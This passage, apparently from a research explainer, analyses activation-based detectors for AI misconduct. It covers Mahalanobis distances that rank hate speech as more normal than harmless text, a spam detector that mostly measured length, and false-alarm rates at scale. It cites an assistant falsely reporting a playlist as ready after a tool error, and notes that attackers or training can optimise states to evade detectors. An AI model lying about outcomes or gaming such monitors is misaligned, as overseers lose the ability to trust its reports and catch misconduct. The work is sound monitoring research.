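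Misconduct can also resemble familiar behaviour. In one MOOD example, a tool for creating a playlist returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. The reply looks like an ordinary truthful confirmation and is a lie only because it contradicts the error message. An attacker or a training process can also optimise a state to look normal to a given detector while the misconduct continues.

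*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) studies cases in which a distance ranks harmful text as more normal than harmless text. The detector uses nine numbers to summarise how a small language model's activations change across layers, then computes a Mahalanobis distance from harmless examples. On hate speech, a linear classifier using those nine numbers had an AUROC of 0.644, but the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. The nine numbers therefore contained some information about the difference, but the distance ranked hate speech as more normal than harmless text more often than not.

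The reason is that a detector scores individual points and not the centres of groups. For a group with centre ν and covariance C, the average squared distance from the reference mean μ is

$$(\nu - \mu)^\top P (\nu - \mu) + \text{tr}(PC)$$

where P is the inverse of the reference covariance, with a small correction. In one dimension, suppose harmless texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hateful texts have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The hateful group's centre is farther away, but its average squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half that of the harmless group. Saghir found this combination of a farther centre and a tighter spread in hate speech, toxic conversations and ironic tweets.

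Artificially equalizing the two groups' spread raised the AUROC on hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545, but lowered it on spam from 0.742 to 0.636. There is no general correction, and we would need labelled examples to know when to flip the sign of the score. The reversals are also small, and in ten other comparisons, five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5 and none was clearly below it.

A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In Saghir's tests, one score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. The score had mostly measured length, which an attacker can easily change.

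A detector can correctly flag unusual processing even when the output is fine. Bob's faulty rule, for example, sometimes gives the right answer. On Llama 3.1, Johnston and colleagues' best detector recognised Bob's questions slightly better when his answer agreed with Alice's (AUROC 0.806) than when the two disagreed (0.766).

### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve serious misconduct, and that a monitor has a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is roughly how the best combination of guard model and detectors performed in MOOD. The monitor catches 45 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which gives 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 223 is genuine. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 840 hours. The guard model alone would catch 39 with the same number of false alarms, so adding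 the detectors catches six more.

For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0045%. MOOD's set of familiar safe conversations has 2,160 examples, so a threshold that strict would average 0.1 false alarms on it. Setting such a threshold reliably would take hundreds of thousands of safe conversations. A stricter threshold also lowers recall. In MOOD, reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered the combination's average recall from about 45% to 35.5%.

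The 1% rate applies only to traffic that resembles the reference data. If 10,000 of the million conversations were in Swahili, the original Mahalanobis combination would flag about 9,840 of them and nearly double the number of false alarms. With the 20 added examples, it would flag about 760.

A detector that needs little compute can still help choose which conversations get a check that needs more. If the second check kept 90% of genuine cases and 1% of false alarms, people would have about 40 genuine cases and 100 false alarms to review. These figures hold if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a second monitor also built without Swahili data would repeat many of the first one's errors.
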